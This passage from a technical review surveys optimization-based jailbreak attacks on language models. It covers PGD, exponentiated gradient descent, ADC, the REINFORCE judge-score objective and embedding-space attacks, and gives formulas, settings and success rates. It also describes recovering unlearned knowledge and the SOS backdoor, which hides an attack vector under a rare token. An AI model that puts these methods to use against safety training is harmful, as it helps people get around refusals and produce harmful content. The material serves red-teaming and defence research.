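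With three or more tokens, this move can make a weight negative. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the same target, it gives (0.86, 0.23, −0.09). Projecting onto the simplex again gives (0.82, 0.18, 0), whose index is 0.30 instead of the target 0.20. Geisler and colleagues accept such errors because the attack repeats the projection at every step. In this example, a second application reaches the target.

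The published pseudocode appears to contain two misprints. First, it gives ψ as the average of the ρ largest entries, minus 1, which is −0.3 in the example and produces weights of (1.2, 0.8, 0.2). *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, gives the correct formula in its appendix. Second, the pseudocode in both papers leaves p unchanged if R ≥ ‖p − c‖, which is exactly when p is too spread out, and pulls more concentrated mixtures back towards c. By the derivation above, the inequality should point the other way.

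Even a correct entropy projection doesn't always lead to the best token. In the toy model, the mixture of 70% A and 30% C has zero loss, so gradient descent stops there. Projecting to an entropy target of 0.20 moves the mixture to about 89% A and 11% C, where the embedding is 0.23 and the loss is 0.14. Gradient descent can now move again, but the gradient points towards C rather than B, the best token, so the next step goes back towards the old mixture.

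### Adjusting the length

Geisler and colleagues also let the attack change the length of the suffix gradually. Each position j gets a number uⱼ between 0 and 1. The attack adds log(uᵢuⱼ) to the score that determines how much attention position i gives to position j. The model exponentiates each score, which turns the added logarithm into a factor of uᵢuⱼ, and then divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores. The factor uᵢ appears in every term of that sum, so it cancels out unless it is zero, leaving only uⱼ.

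If two tokens have equal scores, each gets half of the attention. Setting u to 0.5 for one of them reduces its share to one third, and setting it to 0 hides that token completely. The attack also updates these numbers by gradient descent and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, as image attacks clip pixels.

### Results on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 requests, using the lenient refusal-phrase check.

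| Attack | Success within 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD beat GCG by only four requests. Its main advantage was speed, as it reached the same results as GCG up to ten times as fast on the three models tested.

PGD attacked 25 requests at once, and the 60 seconds is the total time divided by 25. An attacker with only one request could not fill the processor this way and might see a smaller speedup. GCG fills it with trial suffixes for a single request, though limited memory meant that it tested 256 per step on Vicuna instead of the usual 512. GCG also reached its 83% in only about 18 steps, which suggests that Vicuna is easy to break.

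The ablation, which switches parts of the method off, gave these average losses on Vicuna:

| Adjustable length | Entropy projection | Loss (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| Yes | No | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

The differences are too small, given the errors, to establish that either addition helped. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the choice of relaxation accounts for most of the improvement over GBDA. That is plausible, since PGD did well without the additions, but the ablation doesn't isolate the relaxation. For example, PGD also goes back to its best rounded suffix after a period without progress, and they didn't test it without this step.

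### Why GBDA scored 40% here and 4% before

Zou and colleagues also judged answers by looking for refusal phrases, so the judging method doesn't explain the tenfold difference, but tuning may. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 random configurations of GBDA from a range comparable to PGD's, and another 128 with a different annealing schedule. They tuned it on Vicuna itself, using 50 of the 100 requests. GBDA then had time for about 1,760 steps per request.

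The two experiments also used different selections of requests, and may have used different versions of Vicuna and different numbers of steps. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to tuning. It could be a lot, as it was for GCG in the competition that Maloyan and colleagues describe. Comparing 87% with 40% is a much fairer way to judge the new relaxation than comparing it with 4%, because the same team tuned both attacks and tried twice as many configurations for GBDA.

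### PGD and GCG on harder models

In 2025, Geisler and colleagues ran both attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's stricter classifier as the judge. These are the success rates with the usual target sentence:

| Model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% |

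Neither attack is better overall. PGD beat GCG on Llama 3, but that may be partly because it could optimize more tokens: 25 before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had only 20 after it. On Llama 2, PGD did much worse than GCG despite the extra tokens. PGD ran with its original settings, which were tuned on Vicuna.

A GCG step always changes one token. A PGD step changes the weights at every position, but the highest-weighted token at each position often stays the same, so the rounded suffix doesn't change.

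### Exponentiated gradient descent

PGD needs a projection because adding and subtracting can take the weights off the simplex. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply instead. If xⱼ is the weight of token j, gⱼ its gradient and η the step size, the new weight is

xⱼ′ = xⱼ · exp(−ηgⱼ) / Σₖ xₖ · exp(−ηgₖ)

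With the earlier weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gradient (−3, −2, 2) and η = 0.1, the factors are 1.35, 1.22 and 0.82. After division by the total, the weights are about (0.64, 0.29, 0.07). Positive weights stay positive and the division makes them add up to 1, so the method needs no sorting. (The division is itself a projection, if one measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

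The update never removes a token completely, so the method needs another way to concentrate the weights. Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss, both multiplied by a small factor that grows during the search. One is minus the entropy, which favors spreading the weight, and the other is minus the logarithm of the largest weight, which favors concentrating it. Apart from constants, their sum is 0 for a single token, 0 for an even mixture and about −0.25 for a 70/30 mixture. Minimizing the sum can therefore sharpen a very even mixture but doesn't favor reducing it to a single token. In the team's experiments, however, the largest weights rose markedly when both terms were used.

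They also prove that the basic method converges to a critical point if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. They describe this as a point where the gradient is zero, but on the simplex it can also be a boundary point where the loss would fall only in directions that leave the simplex. The proof doesn't cover models with ReLU activations or the version used in the experiments, which adds the Adam optimizer. It also applies only to the relaxed loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the rounded suffix works.

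Biswas and colleagues tested 50 requests from each of four collections. They counted a reply as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was, one with a score above 5.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

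The new method was ahead on all five models, though by only five or six requests out of 200 on Falcon and MPT. When success required a score above 10, GCG was ahead on MPT, by 42.0% to 39.0%. All methods ran for the same number of steps, which gave GCG far more computation, so the new method's advantage is clearer in speed than in success.

The PGD results are less reliable. Geisler's team had not released their code, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version. They used a step size of 0.01, whereas the 2025 REINFORCE paper gives 0.11. They also report that rounding caused large errors despite the entropy projection. Such errors would be expected if they copied the reversed test from the pseudocode, but they don't say whether they did. Small mistakes can greatly affect results in this field. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, raised attack success by up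 to 28% just by correcting faults in existing tools, such as wrong chat formatting and faulty token filtering.

An extended version of the paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), adds tests of transfer to other models. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2 worked on 47.0% of requests to Mistral and 21.0% of requests to GPT-3.5. The table gives no rates for the requests without a suffix, so Mistral may have answered many of them anyway. The team had little success with GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude.

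### From dense to sparse

Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), set the number of tokens in each mixture by how well the attack is going. Their method, ADC, starts with dense mixtures, which contain many tokens, and makes them sparser as it approaches the target sentence. After each gradient step, it keeps only the k largest weights at each position, where

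k = exp(number of target tokens the model gets wrong)

With eight wrong tokens, k is 2,981, so the search has great freedom. With three wrong it is 20, with one it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single token at every position. When k is not a whole number, ADC varies it between positions. For k = 2.7 and 20 positions, it keeps three weights at 14 positions and two at the other six. (The paper also writes k as the exponential of the loss, which would allow values such as the 1.2 in its own example.)

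ADC then sets any negative weights to zero and divides the remaining weights by their sum. This is simple, but it isn't a projection to the nearest point. The next table shows the result of each method on the same weights and gradient.

| Method | Weights after one step |
|---|---|
| PGD, simplex projection only | (0.70, 0.30, 0) |
| PGD with entropy projection to 0.20 | (0.89, 0.11, 0) |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | (0.64, 0.29, 0.07) |
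| ADC with k = 2 | (0.64, 0.36, 0) |
| ADC with k = 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

Hu and colleagues avoid a softmax because its gradient fades near a one-hot vector, as in GBDA, so a token whose weight is close to zero can hardly return. In ADC, the gradient acts on the weight itself, so a discarded token can come back in the next step. (Exponentiated gradient descent has part of the same problem, since multiplying a tiny weight leaves it tiny for many steps.)

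ADC also relies on momentum, which means that each step adds to a running total of earlier gradients. Without momentum, success on AdvBench requests to Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. The rule for choosing k mattered as well:

| Weights kept per position | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

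Keeping two or three weights throughout the attack works almost as well as the adaptive rule on Vicuna, but on Llama-2, whether the attack works at all depends on which one is used. Geisler's team ran their ablation only on Vicuna, which may be why their entropy projection seemed to make so little difference.

### ADC against GCG

Hu and colleagues ran ADC from 16 random starting points for up to 5,000 steps. A hybrid, ADC+, uses eight starting points and, if they all fail, passes the best suffix to GCG for another 100 steps. The table shows success rates on AdvBench, with HarmBench's classifier judging the answers.

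| Task | Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Llama-2-7B | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Zephyr-7B | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Exact strings | Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| | Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

ADC alone did worse than GCG at making Llama-2 produce exact strings, but the hybrid did far better than either. Hu and colleagues found that ADC's large steps slow its convergence once the loss is low. The hybrid seems to work because gradient descent on mixtures is good at finding a promising region and single-token swaps are good at finishing the search there.

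The paper reports that ADC uses at most 93% as much compute as GCG, and ADC+ at most 67%. It lists 2.57 million forward passes for GCG, but 500 steps of 512 trials each, plus the gradients, add up to about 257,000 passes, and only the lower figure is consistent with the percentages.

The hybrid also succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 34.5% for GCG, though the GCG figure comes from HarmBench's published results. On a version of Zephyr trained to resist GCG-style suffixes, the hybrid succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. Transfer to commercial models improved only slightly, from 87% to 90% on GPT-3.5 and from 47% to 52% on GPT-4.

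### The same methods under an equal budget

In the independent random-token test in *Claudini*, the nearly equal averages for GCG, PGD and ADC hide large differences between models.

| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 |

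Of the three methods, ADC did best on three models and worst on the other two. Its poor result on Llama-2 is consistent with its difficulty producing exact strings on that model, and suggests that its 96.2% on requests depended on having an easier target.

The test in *Claudini* counts computation in a way that slightly disadvantages the relaxations. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, whereas Hu and colleagues count it as one because an attack needs no gradients for the model's weights. The higher count increases the computation counted for an ADC step by about a third and hardly affects GCG.

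ADC's settings also transferred poorly between models. Automatic tuning on Qwen lowered ADC's loss there from 8.62 to 5.24, but the same settings raised its loss on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89. The settings tuned for GCG on Qwen improved GCG on all five models.

The best independent evidence on exponentiated gradient descent comes from a version that an AI agent wrote during the same project, with several restarts added. It reached a training loss of 3.61 on Qwen, slightly below the 3.78 that the strongest existing method reached before tuning. An agent's version of ADC reached 0.54 on the same task after several rounds of tuning. The agents tried far more variants of ADC than of the other relaxations, so the gap partly reflects that extra effort.

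## The REINFORCE attack: replacing the fixed target sentence

The attacks so far deal with discrete prompts, but the model's answer is also discrete, because the model samples it token by token. This sampling leaves no usable gradient from a judge's verdict on the finished answer back to the prompt, whereas an image attack can differentiate a class score.

An attacker can relax the model's answer as well as the prompt. Geisler and colleagues mention that Wichers, Denison and Beirami did this in 2024, using Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through both the attacked model and the judge. Most attacks instead follow GCG and raise the probability of a target sentence.

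### How a target sentence misleads the search

Suppose again that a model refuses to write poems about rain, and that the attacker is choosing between two suffixes.

| | Suffix 1 | Suffix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reply begins "Sure, here is a poem about rain" | 60% | 1% |
| Loss on that target sentence | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Chance that the reply contains a poem about rain | 3% | 70% |

With suffix 1, the model usually begins as asked and then explains that it can't write about rain. With suffix 2, it usually starts with the first line of a poem. GCG would choose suffix 1 because it has the lower loss.

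Geisler and colleagues show that the first kind of failure happens in practice. One GCG suffix gave the target sentence a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model went on to write a harmless response that almost mocked the request.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls the target sentence "misspecified", because a model can produce it without answering, and "overconstrained", because it requires wording the model may be unlikely to use. Llama-3, for example, tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure". Changing only those opening words lowered GCG's loss on that model and made the attack succeed more often.

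They also sorted the results of ordinary GCG attacks on 50 harmful requests by type of failure. One type is an "unfaithful" answer, which is off-topic, vague or unrealistic, such as a sarcastic one.

| Model | Success | Refused | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
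| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Gemma-2 rarely refused outright, so better optimization would not fix most of the failed attacks on it. Across the models, attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and over 80% still failed. Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search and wrote the target sentence into the model's reply themselves, which eliminated direct refusals but hardly raised the success rate.

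### Scoring whole answers

Geisler and colleagues replace the target-sentence loss with the quantity the attacker cares about, the average score that a judge gives to the model's answers:

max over x of E_{y∼P(y|x)} [ R(y) ]

Here x is the prompt with its suffix, y is an answer drawn from the model, and R(y) is the judge's score from 0 to 1. If the score equals the probability that the answer is harmful, the average score is the probability of getting a harmful answer. In the rain example, with a judge that detects poems, suffix 1 scores 0.03 and suffix 2, the better one, scores 0.70.

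The average has a gradient even though a single drawn answer does not. Written out, it is the sum of P(y|x)·R(y) over all possible answers. The judge sees the original request and the answer but not the suffix, so only P depends on x. Since ∇P = P·∇log P, the gradient is

∇ₓ E[R(y)] = E_{y∼P(y|x)} [ R(y) · ∇ₓ log P(y|x) ]

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, computing the gradient of each answer's log-probability as GCG does for its target, and weighting each gradient by the answer's score. The attacker needs only the judge's scores, not its gradients. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Reinforcement learning normally uses it to adjust a model's weights, but here the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt.

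Plain REINFORCE has a practical flaw, which is that answers with a score of zero contribute nothing. Geisler and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the others. With K answers, the weight of answer i is

wᵢ = Rᵢ − (0.1 + sum of the other answers' scores) / K

and the loss is minus the sum of wᵢ · log P(yᵢ|x). Answers with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The constant 0.1 makes all the weights slightly negative if every answer scores 0, so the search moves away from all of them.

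### Which answers to sample

At the start of an attack, nearly every random answer is a refusal, so random sampling alone would take very long to find anything to reward. The attack uses up to four answers per step:

- the usual target sentence, extended by the model and with a guaranteed score of at least 0.5 for the original sentence
- one random answer
- the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every position
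- the best harmful answer found so far, once there is one

Only the second is an ordinary random draw, so the result is a biased estimate of the gradient above. Geisler and colleagues accept the bias because it makes the search much more efficient.

The next table applies the formula to the rain example, first while the model still refuses and then after one random answer contains a poem.

| Answer | Score | Weight before the first success | Weight afterwards |
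|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentence | 0.5 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| New random answer (a refusal) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Greedy answer (a refusal) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Saved poem | 1 | – | +0.85 |

At first, the attack mostly pursues the target sentence and avoids the model's current refusals. After a success, it mainly pursues an answer the model has actually given. (The full method also gives early tokens more weight, and when two answers share an opening, it gives that opening the higher of their scores.)

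One run on Llama 3 followed this pattern. A randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7, and the greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The target sentence grew more likely until step 17, then less likely as the search moved to other wording.

### Inside GCG and PGD

In GCG, the new loss replaces the old one throughout. The attack uses its gradient to produce the shortlists and its exact value to choose among the 512 trial suffixes. For each trial suffix, the attack keeps the current answers and weights and recalculates only how probable the suffix makes those answers, because generating new answers each time would take far too long. It leaves out the random answer at this stage because a single unusual draw could misdirect the choice.

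PGD optimizes mixtures of tokens, but the REINFORCE attack rounds the suffix to real tokens before generating answers, so the judge scores replies to real text. The attack then computes the gradient at the unrounded mixture and projects as before.

For the judge, Geisler and colleagues used the classifiers from HarmBench, which output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether an answer is harmful. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and the most likely other token. This score is usually close to 0 or 1 and gives little sense of progress, so in GCG the judge also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of an answer.

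### Results

The table adds the REINFORCE results to the previous section's fixed-target success rates for the same 200 HarmBench requests. GCG ran for 500 steps and PGD for 5,000 with both objectives. The attacks used answers of up to 128 tokens during optimization, and final success was judged on greedily decoded answers of up to 512 tokens.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed target | PGD, REINFORCE |
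|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

REINFORCE did better in all ten comparisons, though PGD gained little on Llama 2, where it already struggled.

The team also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG with the fixed target succeeded on 2% of requests and REINFORCE on 23%. Success rose to 50% when the attack started from the undefended model's harmful answers instead of the usual target sentence. But this test covered only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model, so the 50% isn't directly comparable with the 23%.

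### The score matters more than the gradient

On Llama 3, adding the random answer to the target sentence and then extending the sentence left success at 34% to 36%. Adding the saved harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. The improvement therefore depended on both an answer to imitate and information about what the model would currently say.

Geisler and colleagues also varied separately the two uses of the loss in GCG, shortlisting token swaps and choosing among the resulting trial suffixes. When they used the new loss to choose among suffixes, the gradient of the old target-sentence loss was good enough for shortlisting. Even random swaps then beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, although they were the worst way to propose candidates. The gradient therefore helped, but much less than the change of objective.

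A comparison without gradients supports the same conclusion. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran one word-editing search on Llama-2-7B with four different scores and 100 requests. According to HarmBench's classifier, the search succeeded on 8% of requests when it favored prompts that made "Sure, here is" likely, and on 59% when it favored prompts whose full answers a small trained judge rated as harmful. Random scores gave 1%. The target phrase was shorter than GCG's and did not repeat the request, so it was a weak version of the usual objective. Still, both searches took about 82 seconds per request, so the better result did not come from extra time.

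### Cost and dependence on the judge

A standard GCG step on Llama 3 took about 1.3 seconds. A REINFORCE step took from 2.6 seconds when answers were short and harmless to 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Most of the 13.2 seconds was spent evaluating 512 trial suffixes on 128-token answers. In a comparison on two models, REINFORCE made the average step 9.4 times as long for GCG and 33.3 times as long for PGD.

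The results table therefore compares the attacks at equal numbers of steps, not equal times. To compare them by time, Geisler and colleagues ran fixed-target GCG for 5,000 steps on 50 requests. On Llama 3, both REINFORCE attacks still did better over most time spans. This comparison somewhat favors REINFORCE because the judges used in the search also scored the results. It also doesn't include fixed-target PGD with extra time.

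Optimizing against a judge can also produce answers that exploit its mistakes. The GCG success rates could be inflated in this way because the same classifier guided the search and scored the final answers. The PGD experiments provide a better check because they used a smaller judge during the search and then scored the same 128-token answers with a larger one. Averaged over the five models, success rates were 3 percentage points higher under the smaller judge with the fixed target, and 12.6 points higher with REINFORCE. For REINFORCE on Gemma 1.1 2B, the rate was 96% under the smaller judge and 70% under the larger one. Some of the apparent success therefore came from answers that only the smaller judge counted as successful. The PGD gains in the results table are less affected by this problem because they are based on the larger judge, although both classifiers come from HarmBench and may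 make some of the same mistakes.

Sarcasm may be one weakness in the judge that the attack exploits. Zhu and colleagues labeled 800 GCG answers by hand and found that existing judges, including HarmBench's, often counted incomplete and unfaithful answers as harmful. On Gemma-2, these judges gave a success rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. Several of the REINFORCE suffixes published for Gemma 1.1 7B contain words for sarcasm or parody, which suggests that the search had found this weakness. Geisler and colleagues report no systematic problem in their examples, but the opening lines of one "successful" answer about downloading files advised the reader to avoid illegal ones.

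An automatic judge's reliability seems to depend on the model under attack. Two people checked 200 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B in Wu and colleagues' experiments without seeing the automatic scores. One counted 70.5% as successes and the other 72.5%, compared with 71.0% for HarmBench's classifier. On Gemma-3, which often gave harmful answers without much detail, the classifier counted more answers as successes than a judge that scores how usable an answer is.

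### Cheaper repairs: better target sentences

An attacker can also keep the target-sentence loss and choose a better sentence. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) added to the target sentence a phrase describing the model's own output as harmful. On 50 requests to Llama-2, this raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 82%, but the average number of steps rose from 510 to 955 because the longer sentence was harder to elicit. The full attack, I-GCG, made two further changes to the search and reached 100% in an average of 55 steps.

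That advantage did not carry over to a universal suffix. When Xiao and colleagues ran both methods for 500 steps on Llama-2, I-GCG succeeded on 29.8% of requests and ordinary GCG on 43.7%.

*AdvPrefix* adapts the target sentence to the model and the request. Zhu and colleagues collect possible openings from models without refusal training, then favor those that the attacked model is fairly likely to produce and tends to follow with a full answer. With one such opening per request, GCG's success rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama-3 and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma-2. With these openings, better optimization also helped. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens raised success on Llama-3 to 69.7%, compared with 16.4% for the old target.

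Geisler and colleagues tested these openings with both objectives, using GCG:

| Objective | Opening | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | Usual | 35% | 2% |
| Probability of the opening | Adapted | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | Usual | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | Adapted | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better target sentence produces nearly all of the improvement, and preparing it takes about five minutes per request on two processors. Against circuit breakers, a better target sentence is much less effective without REINFORCE.

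### Cheaper repairs: looser constraints

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, loosened the target in two ways. They stated the desired opening in the prompt to give the model a reason to use it, and they scored only the first few tokens so that unimportant differences in later wording or formatting did not count against a suffix. They optimized universal prompts on Llama-3 and tested them on seven other models.

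| Opening stated in the prompt | Only first tokens scored | Success on Llama-3 | Average on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| No | Yes | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Yes | No | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Scoring fewer tokens did not help by itself. Most of the gain in transfer came from stating the opening, a plain-language instruction that the search did not produce. On Llama-2, when scoring fewer tokens was combined with stating the opening, success fell only slightly, from 81.7% to 77.8%. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the method reached 64.3% on Llama-2, well ahead of GCG and I-GCG.

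### Sampling more answers

All these attacks try to make one answer harmful, usually the greedy one, but an attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate its single final answer. They tested five attacks, including the REINFORCE version of GCG, and found that moving some computation from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. Many of the optimization methods had little effect on how harmful the sampled answers were.

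An attacker who needs only one harmful answer among many can run the search without a target sentence or a judge. Beyer and colleagues propose maximizing the entropy of the answer's first token, which spreads probability from the usual refusal to many other openings. The attacker then samples repeatedly and uses a judge to pick out the harmful answers.

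## Attacks on the embeddings themselves: dropping the requirement of real tokens

The attacks described so far must end with real tokens, because a chatbot accepts only text. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the embedding lookup and give the model any vectors they like. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attack that does this, so it needs no shortlists, relaxations or rounding.

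### Signed gradient steps without rounding

In the usual form of the attack, the attacker places a few extra vectors after the embeddings of the request and adjusts them all at once to make a target sentence more likely:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇L(eₜ))

This is PGD without the projection. The vectors have no size limit and never have to match a token.

In the toy model with α = 0.1, six steps using the sign of the gradient take the embedding from 0 to the ideal value of 0.6, which no token has. Ordinary gradient steps with the same α get shorter as the slope flattens, and six of them reach only about 0.44. On a real model, Schwinn and colleagues needed about ten times as many steps without the sign function.

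The result is a soft prompt. Developers normally tune soft prompts on examples of a useful task, and the attacker uses the same method to train the prompt to produce a compliant opening. An attacker who never rounds the embeddings to real tokens keeps the advantage that soft prompts had over token prompts in Wen and colleagues' tests.

### Success rates and speed

The 2023 attack made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the target sentence for every AdvBench request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG by default tries up to 256,000 suffixes, although it often succeeds sooner.

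*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack with 1, 5 and 20 vectors on four models. The results for the two chatbots are the most relevant, since the other two models were the classifier Llama Guard and a base version of Mistral without chat training.

| Model | Vectors | First answer after the target appeared | Any answer during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 53.8% | 89.4% |
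| | 5 | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| | 20 | 68.5% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| | 5 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| | 20 | 93.3% | 97.9% |

In the last column, the attacker gets about 20 chances, because the team checked the model's answer every 10 steps for 200 steps. The column before it is closer to how Zou and colleagues measured GCG, which succeeded on 56% of single requests to Llama-2 and 99% to Vicuna. The embedding attack is not much more successful than GCG by that measure, but it is much faster.

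These rates are also lenient. They count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the paper's appendix describes generating 100 tokens after the request, the vectors and the target sentence, which suggests that the team supplied the target sentence. Zhu and colleagues found that supplying it removes direct refusals without making many more answers harmful. A separate toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores to Llama-2's answers under attack, but not to Vicuna's.

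One set of vectors can also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimized universal attacks on a quarter of the AdvBench requests and tested them on the rest. On Llama-2, a single vector succeeded on 89.7% of the new requests, while 20 vectors succeeded on 66.9%. Vectors from earlier steps generally did better than the final ones, so the attack seems to overfit, as GCG does in long runs.

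### Why not fine-tune the model instead?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, but Schwinn and colleagues argue that attacking the embeddings is still useful because it takes fewer resources. They fine-tuned Llama-2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, after which it complied with 88.8% of the test requests. A universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. It also used much less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers.

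This comparison covers one model and one short fine-tuning run. Almost anyone who can run the model has the resources to use either method, so the saving barely changes what a malicious user can do.

A better argument for the attack is that it helps researchers find out what information a model contains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can add new information to the model. An embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged, so if the target sentence contains no facts, any facts in the answer probably came from the model.

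### Recovering information a model was trained to forget

Developers sometimes train a model to forget particular material, which they call unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help and optimized embedding vectors to make the model begin its response by agreeing to answer. The openings they optimized for did not contain the answers.

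They also looked for answers inside the model by decoding the vectors at intermediate layers as if each layer were the last. A question counted as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of the answers collected over 100 steps. The table shows the best results.

| Model and method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one answer | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
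| Unlearned model, embedding attack, last layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack and sampling | 38.2% |

The unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place. But random sampling recovered nearly as much as the attack, so most of the gain comes from asking repeatedly. The attack did improve individual answers, with 9.7% correct when it produced the intended opening, compared with 3.6% of random samples. The 38.2% doesn't mean that the attack recovered everything, since the original model had only one chance per question.

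The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The team taught these facts to Llama-2 and then applied two standard unlearning methods to 1% of them. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answers. The attack raised the scores from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. Some of this increase may come from fluent guesses on the right topic, and a test on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much.

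### Who can use embedding attacks

An attacker normally needs the model's weights to compute gradients and to insert the vectors. As with any soft prompt, nobody can type the vectors into a commercial chatbot or use them directly on another model. Schwinn and colleagues therefore think the main danger comes from people who run open models themselves, for example to write malware or operate fake social media accounts.

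However, an attacker can link a vector to ordinary text by tampering with the model before other people download it. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a vector and stores it in the embedding table as the entry for a rare token. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves normally until someone types that token. With the token in the prompt, Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests. The attack works only on the altered copy, but the person who types the token needs neither the weights nor any knowledge of gradients.

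Some systems also take in outside data, such as images, as vectors. Fort (2023) notes in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that some retrieval systems pass documents to the language model as vectors instead of text, so whoever controls the documents' encoding can attack the model directly.

### Adversarial training becomes affordable

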